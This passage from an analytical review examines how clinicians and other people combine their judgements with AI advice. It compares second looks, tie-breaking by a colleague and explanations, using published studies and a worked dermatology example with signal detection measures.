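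Campagner and colleagues apply the theorem to seven sets of clinical data. In every study the clinicians judged first, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was a real system in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and a simulated one in the other five. The uptake rates in the table are calculated from the published counts. The last column shows how often the clinicians would have needed to take correct advice for their final decisions to be more accurate than both their first judgements and the AI's answers. This calculation uses their actual uptake of wrong advice and assumes that they kept their first answer whenever the AI agreed with it.

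| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Uptake of wrong advice | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of correct advice needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 16% | over 29% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 41% | over 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 37% | over 60% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 34% | over 37% |
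| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 34% | over 27% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 77% | over 50% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 81% | over 11% |

In the last three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The clinicians in these studies were more accurate than the AI to begin with, although on the X-rays they led by only three answers out of 288. In the other four studies the AI was ahead, so there were more cases that only the AI got right, and clinicians lost more accuracy when they kept their own answers. Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but human correction failed in those four.

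In the four unsuccessful studies, the teams were less accurate than the AI because clinicians followed it too little. They rejected between 59% and 84% of its correct advice and adopted less than a sixth of its wrong advice. In the knee study, the AI was right and the clinician wrong in 284 cases, and the clinician kept the wrong answer in 238 of them. Campagner and colleagues call this shortfall a "dominance trap" and suggest a different cause, that a strong AI can make people rely on it too much and stop correcting its mistakes.

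This does not mean that the clinicians were good at detecting the AI's errors, since people who ignored the AI altogether would reject all of its wrong advice. In the knee study, clinicians adopted 16% of the correct advice and 9% of the wrong advice, so they usually kept their first answer. The comparison also can't show that a stronger AI changes how people behave, because the tasks, clinicians and AI systems differed between studies. To test that, a study would have to vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the cases and the kind of clinician the same.

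### Why confidence is not enough

A clinic that has to settle a dispute before it can learn who was right might ask the dermatologist and the AI each for a probability and follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule of this kind is safe in general, even when both know how reliable their own probabilities are.

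Peng and colleagues prove a theorem about *calibrated* parties. If a calibrated dermatologist gives each of 100 moles a 90% chance of being malignant, about 90 of them are. The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the two parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. If the rule never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the cases, it must in effect always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities therefore does worse than either party alone on some sets of cases, and so does following the more confident party.

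An example built on their proof shows how this can happen. The dermatologist and the AI assess 41 moles, of which 37 are malignant and 4 are harmless. The dermatologist is certain that one of the malignant moles is malignant and gives each of the other 40 a 90% chance of being malignant. The AI is certain that 36 of the malignant moles are malignant. It gives a 20% chance to each of the other 5, which are the 4 harmless moles and the one the dermatologist is certain about. Both are calibrated, since 36 of the dermatologist's 40 moles and 1 of the AI's 5 are malignant. On the 4 harmless moles, her 90% is further from 50% than the AI's 20%, so the rule selects her answer, which is wrong each time.

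If we add 41 similar moles on which the two parties swap roles, each party is wrong on 5 of the 82 moles, but the rule is wrong on 8. Whenever one party gave 90% and the other 20%, the one that gave 20% was right. To know this, either party would have needed data on how *both* sets of answers related to the truth, not just its own record.

The theorem has one exception, which is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That party is then never wrong, so the other can safely defer to it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. A probability of 99% does not guarantee a correct answer, and people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

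The theorem covers rules that use a calibrated probability from both the person and the AI for every case. Campagner and colleagues describe it too narrowly, as covering rules that use only each party's overall accuracy. The theorem doesn't rule out complementarity. Averaging may work well for a particular clinic, and independent predictions or data on both parties' past answers can give reason to expect this. The proof covers yes-or-no questions and does not obviously extend to questions with more options.

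Peng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a second look, because the dermatologist re-examines the mole and may notice something that neither probability reflected. The theorem therefore gives no indication of whether she will succeed.

Data on both parties may also not be enough to choose well between them in practice. Shi and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit rules for choosing between the raters and the AI, then tried the rules on new questions. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the raters or the AI alone, whichever was better. Choosing correctly every time would have gained more than ten points.

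### Does one correlation decide the matter?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that a rule combining answers and confidence can beat both the person and the AI if and only if the correlation between their errors, φ, is below a threshold. If this were right, a clinic could measure φ and know whether a team was worth trying.

The published threshold is inconsistent. For two equally accurate parties, the printed formula reduces to

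threshold = accuracy² ÷ (1 − accuracy).

For two parties that are each 80% accurate, the formula gives a threshold of 0.64 ÷ 0.2 = 3.2 for the correlation between their errors, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The accompanying text gives 0.8 for the same pair. Guo and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation for parties close to chance, and at 50% accuracy it does give 0.5, as their text implies. But the threshold passes 1 at an accuracy of about 62%, and above that it excludes no possible correlation. They also warn that near-perfect parties need almost uncorrelated errors, although their rule of thumb, a threshold equal to the accuracy, would allow a correlation close to 1.

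A related formula for the largest possible gain gives the wrong answer in a simple case. For two people who answer by tossing separate coins, it gives a team accuracy of 75%, but no way of combining two coin tosses can do better than 50%.

The error correlation and the two accuracies together determine how many disputes there are, but not how well anyone settles them. Suppose two parties are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Out of 1,000 cases, each party would be the only one right in 16, which makes 32 disputes. If the more confident party were right in 24 of them, following it would give 808 right answers, compared with 800 for either party alone. Yet the text says no rule can help at this correlation. The correlation cannot rule out such a gain without an assumption about confidence in disputed cases.

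Guo and colleagues also report a test on human and AI classifications of images. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average. The 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. But pairs that share fewer mistakes have more to gain, so almost any threshold would produce a similar contrast. The number of pairs is also puzzling, because pairing each of 145 participants with each of 20 models, as the paper describes, would make 2,900 pairs rather than 4,000.

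In other models, as in Byun and Wilder's condition for forecasts, the tolerable overlap depends on more than one quantity. A clinic that knows only φ therefore can't tell whether its team will beat the AI. Byun and Wilder also extend their condition to yes-or-no investment decisions. In one of their simulations, with the error correlation fixed at 0.8, combining forecasts still improved on the person alone once her forecasts were noisier than the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent evidence even when they rely on the same information. Complementarity then requires an AI strong enough to help her but not so strong that it would do better without her, and this range narrows as they share more information.

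### Mistakes that agreement hides

A review triggered by disagreement misses the mistakes that the dermatologist and the AI share. In the running example, they share 30 mistakes when their errors are independent and 100 when their errors overlap heavily. An agreed answer is therefore wrong 4% of the time with independent errors (30 of 710) and 12% with high overlap (100 of 850). The raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of Shi and colleagues' items.

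The disputes don't show how many of these shared mistakes there are. Suppose the clinic biopsies every disputed mole and finds that the AI was right on 100 and the dermatologist on 50. These counts match the high-overlap example, where the AI is 85% accurate, the dermatologist is 80% accurate, and they share 100 mistakes. The counts would be the same if the AI were 95% accurate, the dermatologist were 90% accurate, and they shared no mistakes. The clinic therefore learns that the AI is five percentage points more accurate than the dermatologist, but not how accurate either of them is.

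The clinic can distinguish the two situations by checking a random sample of the agreed cases, for example by biopsy. With high overlap, a sample of 100 agreed moles would contain about 12 wrong answers. Finding 12 would put the error rate among agreed cases at roughly 7% to 20%, with 95% confidence. If the person and the AI never shared a mistake, the audit would find no errors, and 100 correct answers would suggest an error rate below about 3%.

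Random audits are an inefficient way to correct mistakes. When errors overlap heavily, 100 audited cases would yield 12 corrections, while 100 disputed cases would contain 67 of the dermatologist's mistakes. With independent errors, the figures are 4 and 59. The main benefit of a random audit is therefore the estimate it provides, unless shared mistakes are very common or have very serious consequences.

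If no biopsy is possible and someone merely examines the agreed cases again, the review can also do harm. It raises accuracy only if

both wrong × share corrected > both right × share spoiled.

When the person's and the AI system's errors overlap heavily, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the shared mistakes raises accuracy only if they make fewer than 5.3% of the right answers wrong. The limit falls to 1.8% when the errors are independent.

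In Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI had shared, which raised accuracy in one study and lowered it in another. In the colorectal study, clinicians corrected 245 of 1,371 shared mistakes and made 173 of 6,637 shared right answers wrong, a net gain of 72 right answers. In the knee study, they corrected 1 of 83 shared mistakes and made 11 of 958 shared right answers wrong, a net loss of 10. These were not audits, and the clinicians could see that the AI agreed with them, which may have discouraged some from reconsidering.

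An auditor who doesn't know the agreed answer avoids that influence but may still make the same mistake, especially if the auditor is another AI system. On Shi and colleagues' held-out questions, φ was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between the human raters and the models. A second model would therefore be more likely than the raters to repeat the first one's errors.

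## Looking again oneself or asking a second person

When a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about a mole, the clinic can ask the dermatologist to look again or ask a colleague to break the tie. Either option takes one more examination. The colleague has seen neither answer and only needs to be good at diagnosing moles. The dermatologist already knows both answers, so she must also judge whether the AI is right in this case.

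### Discrimination and response bias

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, counts reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A single adoption rate isn't enough to measure this, because a dermatologist who adopts 80% of the correct advice may also adopt 80% of the incorrect advice.

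Signal detection theory turns the two uptake rates into a measure of discrimination and a measure of willingness. It assumes that each contradicting answer from the AI strikes the dermatologist as more or less believable. Correct advice seems more believable on average, but some wrong advice seems believable too. She adopts the advice if it seems believable enough to pass her threshold. Her discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the average believability of correct advice and that of wrong advice, in standard deviations. Her *response bias*, *c*, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those averages. If c is positive she is reluctant to change her answer, and if it is negative she changes it readily. The formulas are

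d′ = z(uptake of correct advice) − z(uptake of wrong advice)

c = −½ × [z(uptake of correct advice) + z(uptake of wrong advice)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 34% becomes −0.41 and 20% becomes −0.84. Someone who adopts 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice therefore has a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. With a d′ of 0.43, she would find a correct piece of advice more believable than a wrong one about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

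In the table, d′ stays at 0.43 and only her willingness to follow advice changes. The table first uses the running example with independent errors, then swaps the person's and the AI's accuracies.

| Response bias (c) | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Final accuracy if the AI is stronger (85% against 80%) | Final accuracy if the person is stronger (85% against 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
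| 0.63 (reluctant) | 34% | 20% | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| 0 (neutral) | 58% | 42% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| −0.63 (willing) | 80% | 66% | 85.7% | 83.4% |

A lower threshold lets in more correct advice and more wrong advice. If the AI is the stronger party, more of the contradicting advice is correct, so a person who moves from neutral towards willing gains more than she loses. If the AI is the weaker party, the same move costs her accuracy. The best threshold is the one at which a small change would gain as much as it loses, which gives

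best c = −ln(only AI right ÷ only person right) ÷ d′.

For two equally accurate parties, the best c is 0. In the running example, it is −0.81 when the AI is more accurate than the person and 0.81 when it is less accurate. Someone whose c is above 0.81 could gain by following a less accurate AI slightly more often, but only until their c falls to 0.81.

Overall accuracy can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the same two measures to the evidence in a case rather than to the advice. People were about equally accurate with different kinds of AI support, but those who received a recommendation required less evidence before deciding. Subject expertise did not prevent this.

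### Advice and tie-breaking in ten datasets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared AI advice with the "hybrid confirmation tree", a procedure that accepts an answer if the person and the AI agree and uses a tie-breaker if they don't. They used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Every decision had two options, such as malignant or benign.

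For the advice procedure, Berger and colleagues used the decisions of people who had received AI advice. For the tie-break procedure, they formed every ordered pair of people who had judged the same cases without AI, then worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided.

| Task | AI alone | Cases needing a tie-breaker | Gain of tie-breaking over advice, in percentage points (95% interval) |
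|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 49% | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) |
| Rearrest | 67% | 38% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) |
| Skin cancer, 24 cases | 83% | 35% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 42% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) |
| Skin cancer, 196 cases | 80% | 33% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) |
| News headlines | 52% | 48% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 20% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 84% | 22% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
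| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 25% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 84% | 30% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) |

Tie-breaking did better in all ten datasets, although four of the intervals include zero. It improved sensitivity in every dataset but specificity in only half of them. For the moles, that would mean finding more cancers but not always recognizing more harmless moles as harmless.

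The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). This figure counts every case equally, so the rearrest data, with more than half of the cases, carry more than half of the weight. The simple average of the ten gains, 3.4 points, is a better guide to how large the gain might be on a new kind of task.

### Why the tie-breakers did better

People and the AI disagreed in about 33% of cases on average. Disagreements where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those where it was wrong made up 13% (the figures are rounded). People adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, but they resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of disputes where it was wrong.

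In 1,000 cases there would be about 340 disputes, with the AI right in 210 and wrong in 130. Advised people would decide 71 of the 210 and 104 of the 130 correctly, a total of 175, or 52%. Tie-breakers would decide 149 of the 210 and 61 of the 130 correctly, a total of 210, or 62%. On these averages, tie-breakers did clearly better than advised people but no better than accepting the AI's answer in every dispute, which would also be right 210 times.

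The averages combine tasks with different results. Berger and colleagues report that tie-breaking narrowed the gap on tasks where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, and did even better than advised people on tasks where they had already done better than the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* attributes the weaker results of advice to poor discrimination in its abstract, and adds in its discussion that people were too reluctant to change their answers. The pooled rates suggest that reluctance mattered more. The tie-breakers' answers matched the AI's in 71% of disputes where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. The same formulas give them a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31, though these numbers describe only how their answers lined up with the AI's, since they never saw its advice. Their d′ was hardly higher than the advised people's 0.43, but their c was far below the advised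 people's 0.63. The tie-breakers had no earlier answer to hold on to and gave the AI's answer far more often, and the AI was usually right.

The d′ is not always this low. In the seven clinical studies described earlier, it ranged from about 0.35 for knee MRI to about 2.2 for spinal X-rays.

Berger and colleagues used each dataset's d′ and c to predict whether advice or tie-breaking would be more accurate, and 37 of their 41 predictions were right, including predictions for explained advice and for people of different skill. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so people could have matched or beaten the tie-break procedure just by following the AI more often. In the book-review data, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people would have needed to get much better at telling good advice from bad, because changing how readily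 they followed the AI would not have been enough.

### Working the running example

The table applies the pooled rates to the running example. It is only an illustration, since the rates are averages over ten other tasks and a real clinic's rates could be quite different.

| Procedure | Independent errors | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Dermatologist looks again | 83.4% | 82.4% |
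| Tie-breaker decides disputes | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| AI alone | 85.0% | 85.0% |

If the errors are independent, for example, the tie-break procedure gets 857 cases right: the 680 that both the dermatologist and the AI got right, 71% of the 170 that only the AI got right, and 47% of the 120 that only the dermatologist got right.

The dermatologist could come close to this by herself. If she kept her d′ of 0.43 but had the tie-breakers' response bias, she would reach 85.4%. If she stayed as reluctant as she is, she would need a d′ of about 0.9 to match them. With the clinicians' rates from the spinal X-ray study, she would reach 92.6%, well above the tie-breakers.

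### Why disputed cases are harder than average

A simple formula for tie-breaking gives a much more favourable result. If the two people and the AI all make independent errors and the two people are equally accurate, then

accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × P + (1 − P) × A × P,

where P is a person's accuracy and A is the AI's. The three terms cover the cases that both get right, the disputes in which the tie-breaker rightly supports the first person, and the disputes in which the tie-breaker rightly supports the AI. For the running example the formula gives 0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136, or 91.2%.

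The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that a tie-breaker who is right on 80% of all cases is also right on 80% of disputes. But in every dispute, either the person or the AI has already made a mistake, which suggests that something about the case is misleading. Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers were right in only about 62% of disputes. When the AI was wrong, they were right slightly less than half the time, because whatever misled the AI often misled them too.

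The effect can cancel the benefit completely. The high overlap in the running example could come from 250 hard cases on which the dermatologist is wrong 80% of the time and the AI 50%. Suppose her colleague is as accurate as she is on both easy and hard cases. He gets all 25 of the easy disputes right but only 25 of the 125 hard ones. The procedure gives 800 right answers, the same as the dermatologist alone.

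*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tests the procedure on six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. If errors are independent and people are right 80% of the time, tie-breaking should beat any AI less than about 94% accurate. But tie-breaking did worse than the AI alone in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people. In five of the six, people's answers were more closely related to each other than to the AI's. A second person is therefore likely to repeat some of the first person's mistakes, although usually less often than the first person would on a second look.

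### Who breaks the tie

The benefit depended a good deal on the tie-breaker's skill. In five studies the same people had judged cases with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues could sort them into thirds by their accuracy without AI. People in all three groups were more accurate with advice than alone, and accuracy on their cases was higher still with a tie-breaker. The table gives the gain or loss, in percentage points, from using a tie-breaker instead of giving advice to the first person.

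| First person | Tie-breaker of any skill | Low-skill tie-breaker | Middle-skill tie-breaker | High-skill tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 8.0 | −1.0 | 9.3 | 17.0 |
| Middle skill | 3.2 | −3.3 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| High skill | 1.9 | −2.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in discrimination or response bias. Low performers were not noticeably more willing to follow the AI, although they had more to gain from a lower threshold for doing so.

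The estimated gains from skilled tie-breakers are probably somewhat too high. Berger and colleagues ranked people's skill using the same judgements that then broke the ties, so some people reached the top third partly by luck, and the calculation counts their lucky answers again. This matters little for colonoscopy, where each doctor judged 504 lesions, but more for one of the skin-cancer studies, where each dermatologist judged about 15. A clinic would have to choose its tie-breakers by their performance on past cases and would probably gain less.

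### Recorded judgements and a working clinic

The people in these ten datasets all judged ordinary sets of cases, and Berger and colleagues combined their answers afterwards, so nobody worked as a tie-breaker. In a clinic, a tie-breaker would know that every mole she received was disputed. She might examine each one more carefully, or she might call more moles malignant to be safe. Seeing harder cases all day could also tire her or change her idea of what a normal mole looks like. The first dermatologist might become less careful because she expected a colleague to catch her mistakes. The recorded judgements can't show any of these effects or how long patients would wait for the second judgement.

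The evidence on advice has a different weakness, because much of it did not come from second looks in the strict sense. In the deepfake and rearrest experiments and the smaller skin-cancer one, people answered, saw the advice and could then revise. In the larger skin-cancer experiment, clinicians judged all their cases without AI and then went through them again with it. In the colonoscopy studies, at least two weeks passed between the two rounds, so some of the changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the advice.

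In the other four datasets, one group judged without AI and another with it, so Berger and colleagues had to infer from the difference between the groups how many people had changed their minds. If a group moved away from the AI's answer, they counted that group's uptake of the answer as zero. The 34% and 80% are therefore partly estimates. In the headline data, the AI also often answered "unsure" for true headlines, which the analysis counted as wrong.

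A direct test would randomly assign each disputed case, as it arises, to either the first person or a colleague. This would compare the two procedures on disputes from the same pool and include any effect of people behaving differently when they know their role.

### Students who revised their own answers

An earlier experiment shows that people can gain a lot by revising their own answers. In *Correcting User Decisions Based on Incorrect Machine Learning Decisions*, Goldberg, Salnikov and colleagues (2024) asked computer-science students at Boston University to name the artist after hearing ten seconds of a song. The students then heard the clip again, saw a machine's answer and gave a final answer. The machine was right on 66.7%, 75% or 80% of the songs, depending on the test, and the students did not know how accurate it was.

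In all three tests, the average student was more accurate than the machine at first and still improved. The students' average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.1%, from 81.0% to 87.6% and from 85.4% to 90.7%. The next table groups students by how the accuracy of their first answers compared with the machine's. "Close" means within 15% of the machine's accuracy.

| Machine's accuracy | Students well below the machine | Students close to the machine | Students well above the machine |
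|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 37.6% → 62.2% | 67.7% → 75.7% | 94.7% → 92.3% |
| 75% | 47.9% → 70.4% | 75.4% → 83.5% | 97.6% → 96.8% |
| 80% | 43.3% → 72.2% | 82.9% → 88.4% | 100% → 97.8% |

The weakest students improved the most on their first answers but still finished below the machine. Only students close to the machine's accuracy finished ahead of both their first answers and the machine, beating the better of the two by 5.5 to 8 points. The strongest students lost a little. Those who got everything right at first had nothing to correct, and they gave up roughly 6% to 11% of the answers that the machine wrongly contradicted.

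Goldberg and colleagues conclude that a private disagreement makes people think harder. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every student heard the clip a second time and no group heard it again without the machine's answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hearing the clip again. They also did not compare private with public disagreements, and wrong answers had no consequences for the students.

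The task may explain much of the result. A student who can't think of the artist may recognise the name when they see it, and can then check it against the song. In many decisions, people can't check a suggested answer this way.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a separate experiment on tasks of that kind, with the same sequence of answer, advice and revision as the song test. Online participants in Japan predicted from short profiles whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. Each piece of advice came with a short explanation. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice, and the AI systems were right 70% of the time.

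With advice from one AI, participants adopted 59% of the correct advice and 51% of the wrong advice about income. The figures were 36% and 27% for reoffending, and 42% and 44% for dating. The implied d′ is about 0.2 for the first two tasks and close to zero for dating. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, their final answers were right only 46% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

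Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some participants advice from three or five AI systems. Decisions about income and dating were more accurate with three systems than with one, but five brought no further improvement. Participants followed the advice of three systems much more readily when all three agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. For income, they followed correct advice 90% of the time when the systems agreed and 46% when they were divided. They followed wrong advice 79% of the time when the systems agreed and 40% when they were divided.

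### Showing the first person a colleague's opinion

A clinic could also show the dermatologist a colleague's opinion and still let her decide. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three experiments with online workers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The participants had advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the reviews, and some also saw another worker's answer. They did not record an initial judgement, so *over-reliance* here means giving the AI's answer when it was wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting the AI's answer when it was right.

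In the first experiment, with 428 participants, a peer's opinion reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When the peers usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. If the effects were the same size with other AI systems, a second opinion would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

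But the peers were not very accurate. Lu and colleagues had chosen them for how often they agreed with the AI. From the published agreement rates, one can calculate that the peers who agreed most often were right on about 72% of the reviews, the middle group on 52% and those who agreed least on 42%. Two of the three groups therefore did about as well as guessing or worse. Participants followed the AI less when one of these peers contradicted it, but not more when the peer agreed. An experienced colleague's opinion might have a better effect.

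In the second experiment, with 516 participants, it made no clear difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that received a second opinion.

The third experiment, with 336 participants, let people ask for the peer's opinion. Simply having this option still increased under-reliance. Among the 31 people who asked at least once for the opinion of peers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73% compared with 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers only people who chose to ask, and matching on age, education and similar details may not remove every difference between them and the people without the option.

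A second opinion of this kind still leaves the first person to decide, with another piece of advice to judge, whereas a tie-breaker makes the decision for her. The weak results of Lu and colleagues' experiments are therefore not evidence against tie-breaking.

### Choosing between the procedures

In the running example with independent errors, the dermatologist must re-examine 290 of 1,000 moles for a second look, or a colleague must examine them for a tie-breaker. At the pooled rates, a second look gives 34 more right answers than the dermatologist alone, and a tie-breaker gives 57 more. Accepting the AI's answer in all 290 disputes would give 50 more and take no one's time. With high overlap there are 150 disputes, and the gains are 24 for a second look, 44.5 for a tie-breaker and 50 for accepting the AI's answer. On these numbers, a clinic has little reason to use either procedure if it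 may let the AI decide and the AI is reliably more accurate than the dermatologist.

Many clinics may not let the AI decide. Berger and colleagues argue that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and moral responsibility, and they cite the European AI Act, which requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Under their procedure, the clinic always acts on an answer that at least one person has given, but that person may not have reviewed the AI's work. In a dispute, a colleague who has never met the patient can overrule the dermatologist who has, without hearing her reasons. If the dermatologist takes a second look herself instead, the decision stays with the person who knows the patient and has to explain the diagnosis.

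Asking a second person to break ties between a person and an AI is easier to justify where several people already judge each case. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time and all errors are independent, a majority vote of three people would be 89.6% accurate. It would need an average of 2.32 human judgements per case, provided the third person votes only when the first two disagree. Tie-breaking would be 91.2% accurate and need an average of 1.29. Real errors are not independent, but across six datasets *The hybrid confirmation tree* found tie-breaking 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

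A clinic can also set the AI to favour one kind of error. If the AI calls nearly every mole malignant, the clinic clears a mole only when two people separately judge it harmless. This catches more cancers, but it causes more unnecessary biopsies and requires a tie-breaker for most of the moles the first dermatologist would have cleared.

Skilled tie-breakers are scarce, and Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior doctors for the disputes while less experienced doctors make the first judgements. If a third of cases are disputed and each takes as long as an ordinary one, the disputes from three junior doctors would fill one senior doctor's time. Disputed cases are harder, so they would probably take longer. If only one of the weaker doctors is available to break the tie, the pairing results suggest it is better to give the first doctor AI advice and let her decide.

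## Whether explanations help people settle a disagreement

A clinic that leaves disputed moles with the dermatologist needs her to be good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Designers of AI systems often try to help by adding an explanation to each answer. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The explanation gives the AI's actual reasons.
2. The dermatologist can check those reasons.
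3. The check turns out differently for right and wrong advice.
4. She acts on the result.

Suppose a dermatologist judges a mole harmless, but the AI calls it malignant because its border is irregular. She looks at the border again. If it is smooth, she keeps her answer, and if she finds an irregular stretch she had missed, she changes it. But some harmless moles also have irregular borders, so she could confirm the AI's reason even though its answer is wrong.

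### What each kind of explanation lets a person check

| Form | What the dermatologist sees | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | The parts of the photograph that most affected the AI's answer | Whether anything unusual is there |
| Similar examples | Earlier moles that resemble this one, with their diagnoses | Whether they really look alike |
| Stated confidence | "Malignant, 82%" | Nothing about this mole |
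| Written rationale | A few sentences on colour, border and shape | Each claim, if she has the time and the knowledge |
| Checkable evidence | A quotation with its source, or a mark where a named feature should be | The source or the marked spot itself |

The forms of explanation overlap, since a written rationale may cite sources. Some take more work to check than others, and some decisions have to be made before any check is possible. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) contrasts chatbots, whose users can quickly look up a fact elsewhere, with many decision-support systems, whose users can't verify the advice before they have to decide. A judge, for example, can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. An explanation of the risk score can point to the defendant's age and prior offences, but the judge already has that information.

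### Persuasion without discrimination

An explanation can make an answer more convincing without helping anyone check it. Correct and wrong advice then become more believable by the same amount, so the dermatologist accepts both more often but is no better at telling them apart (d′ stays the same).

The table starts from the uptake rates that Berger and colleagues found for advice. The second row adds an explanation that makes every answer half a standard deviation more believable. The third row adds one that doubles d′ without changing her response bias. The last two columns apply these rates to the running example, assuming independent errors.

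| Explanation | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice | d′ | Final accuracy if the AI is stronger | Final accuracy if the person is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Makes every answer more persuasive | 53% | 37% | 0.43 | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Improves discrimination | 42% | 15% | 0.86 | 85.4% | 87.6% |

An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow an AI's advice helps only when the AI is more accurate than they are. An experiment with a strong AI could therefore find that explanations raise accuracy even if participants learned nothing about which answers to trust. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) guards against this by separately recording how often people followed or overrode the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

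### Sixteen conditions with explained advice

Berger and colleagues compared tie-breaking with both plain and explained advice. They used 16 conditions from three earlier experiments, in which 1,423 people made 50,390 decisions on 516 cases. Tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in 2 and less accurate in 3. The last 3 all used the hotel-review task, where people without AI did little better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

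The count of 11 includes every condition in which tie-breaking had a better than even chance of being ahead by more than one percentage point, but in seven of them the 95% interval includes zero. In three of the other four, participants saw highlighted words or similar reviews but not the AI's answer, so they had no advice to accept or reject. Only the skin-cancer experiment clearly favors tie-breaking over explained advice.

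Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment is more useful for comparing explanations with one another. Online workers, 80 in each condition, judged whether reviews were genuine or fake. Berger and colleagues compared every condition with the same tie-break results, so subtracting one comparison from another shows roughly how far each condition was from the one that showed only the AI's answer. A heatmap here colours words by their influence on the AI's answer.

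| What participants saw | Accuracy compared with the AI's answer alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI's answer and a statement of the AI's accuracy | about +13 |
| AI's answer and a heatmap | about +11 |
| AI's answer and similar reviews | about +8 |
| AI's answer and a random heatmap | about +7 |
| Heatmap without the AI's answer | about −4 |
| Highlighted words without the AI's answer | about −6 |
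| Similar reviews without the AI's answer | about −7 |

A random heatmap, which reveals nothing about the AI's reasons, raised participants' scores about two-thirds as much as the real heatmap did. The difference of three or four points is small for groups of this size. The accuracy statement raised scores the most, though it gave no reason to believe any particular answer. The AI was far more accurate than the participants, so almost anything that led them to follow it more often would have raised their scores.

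The first step of the argument held unusually well in this experiment because the AI was a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, so a heatmap can show what produced its answer. The problems were in the next two steps. A reader who learns that a word counted towards "fake" still can't tell whether it should have.

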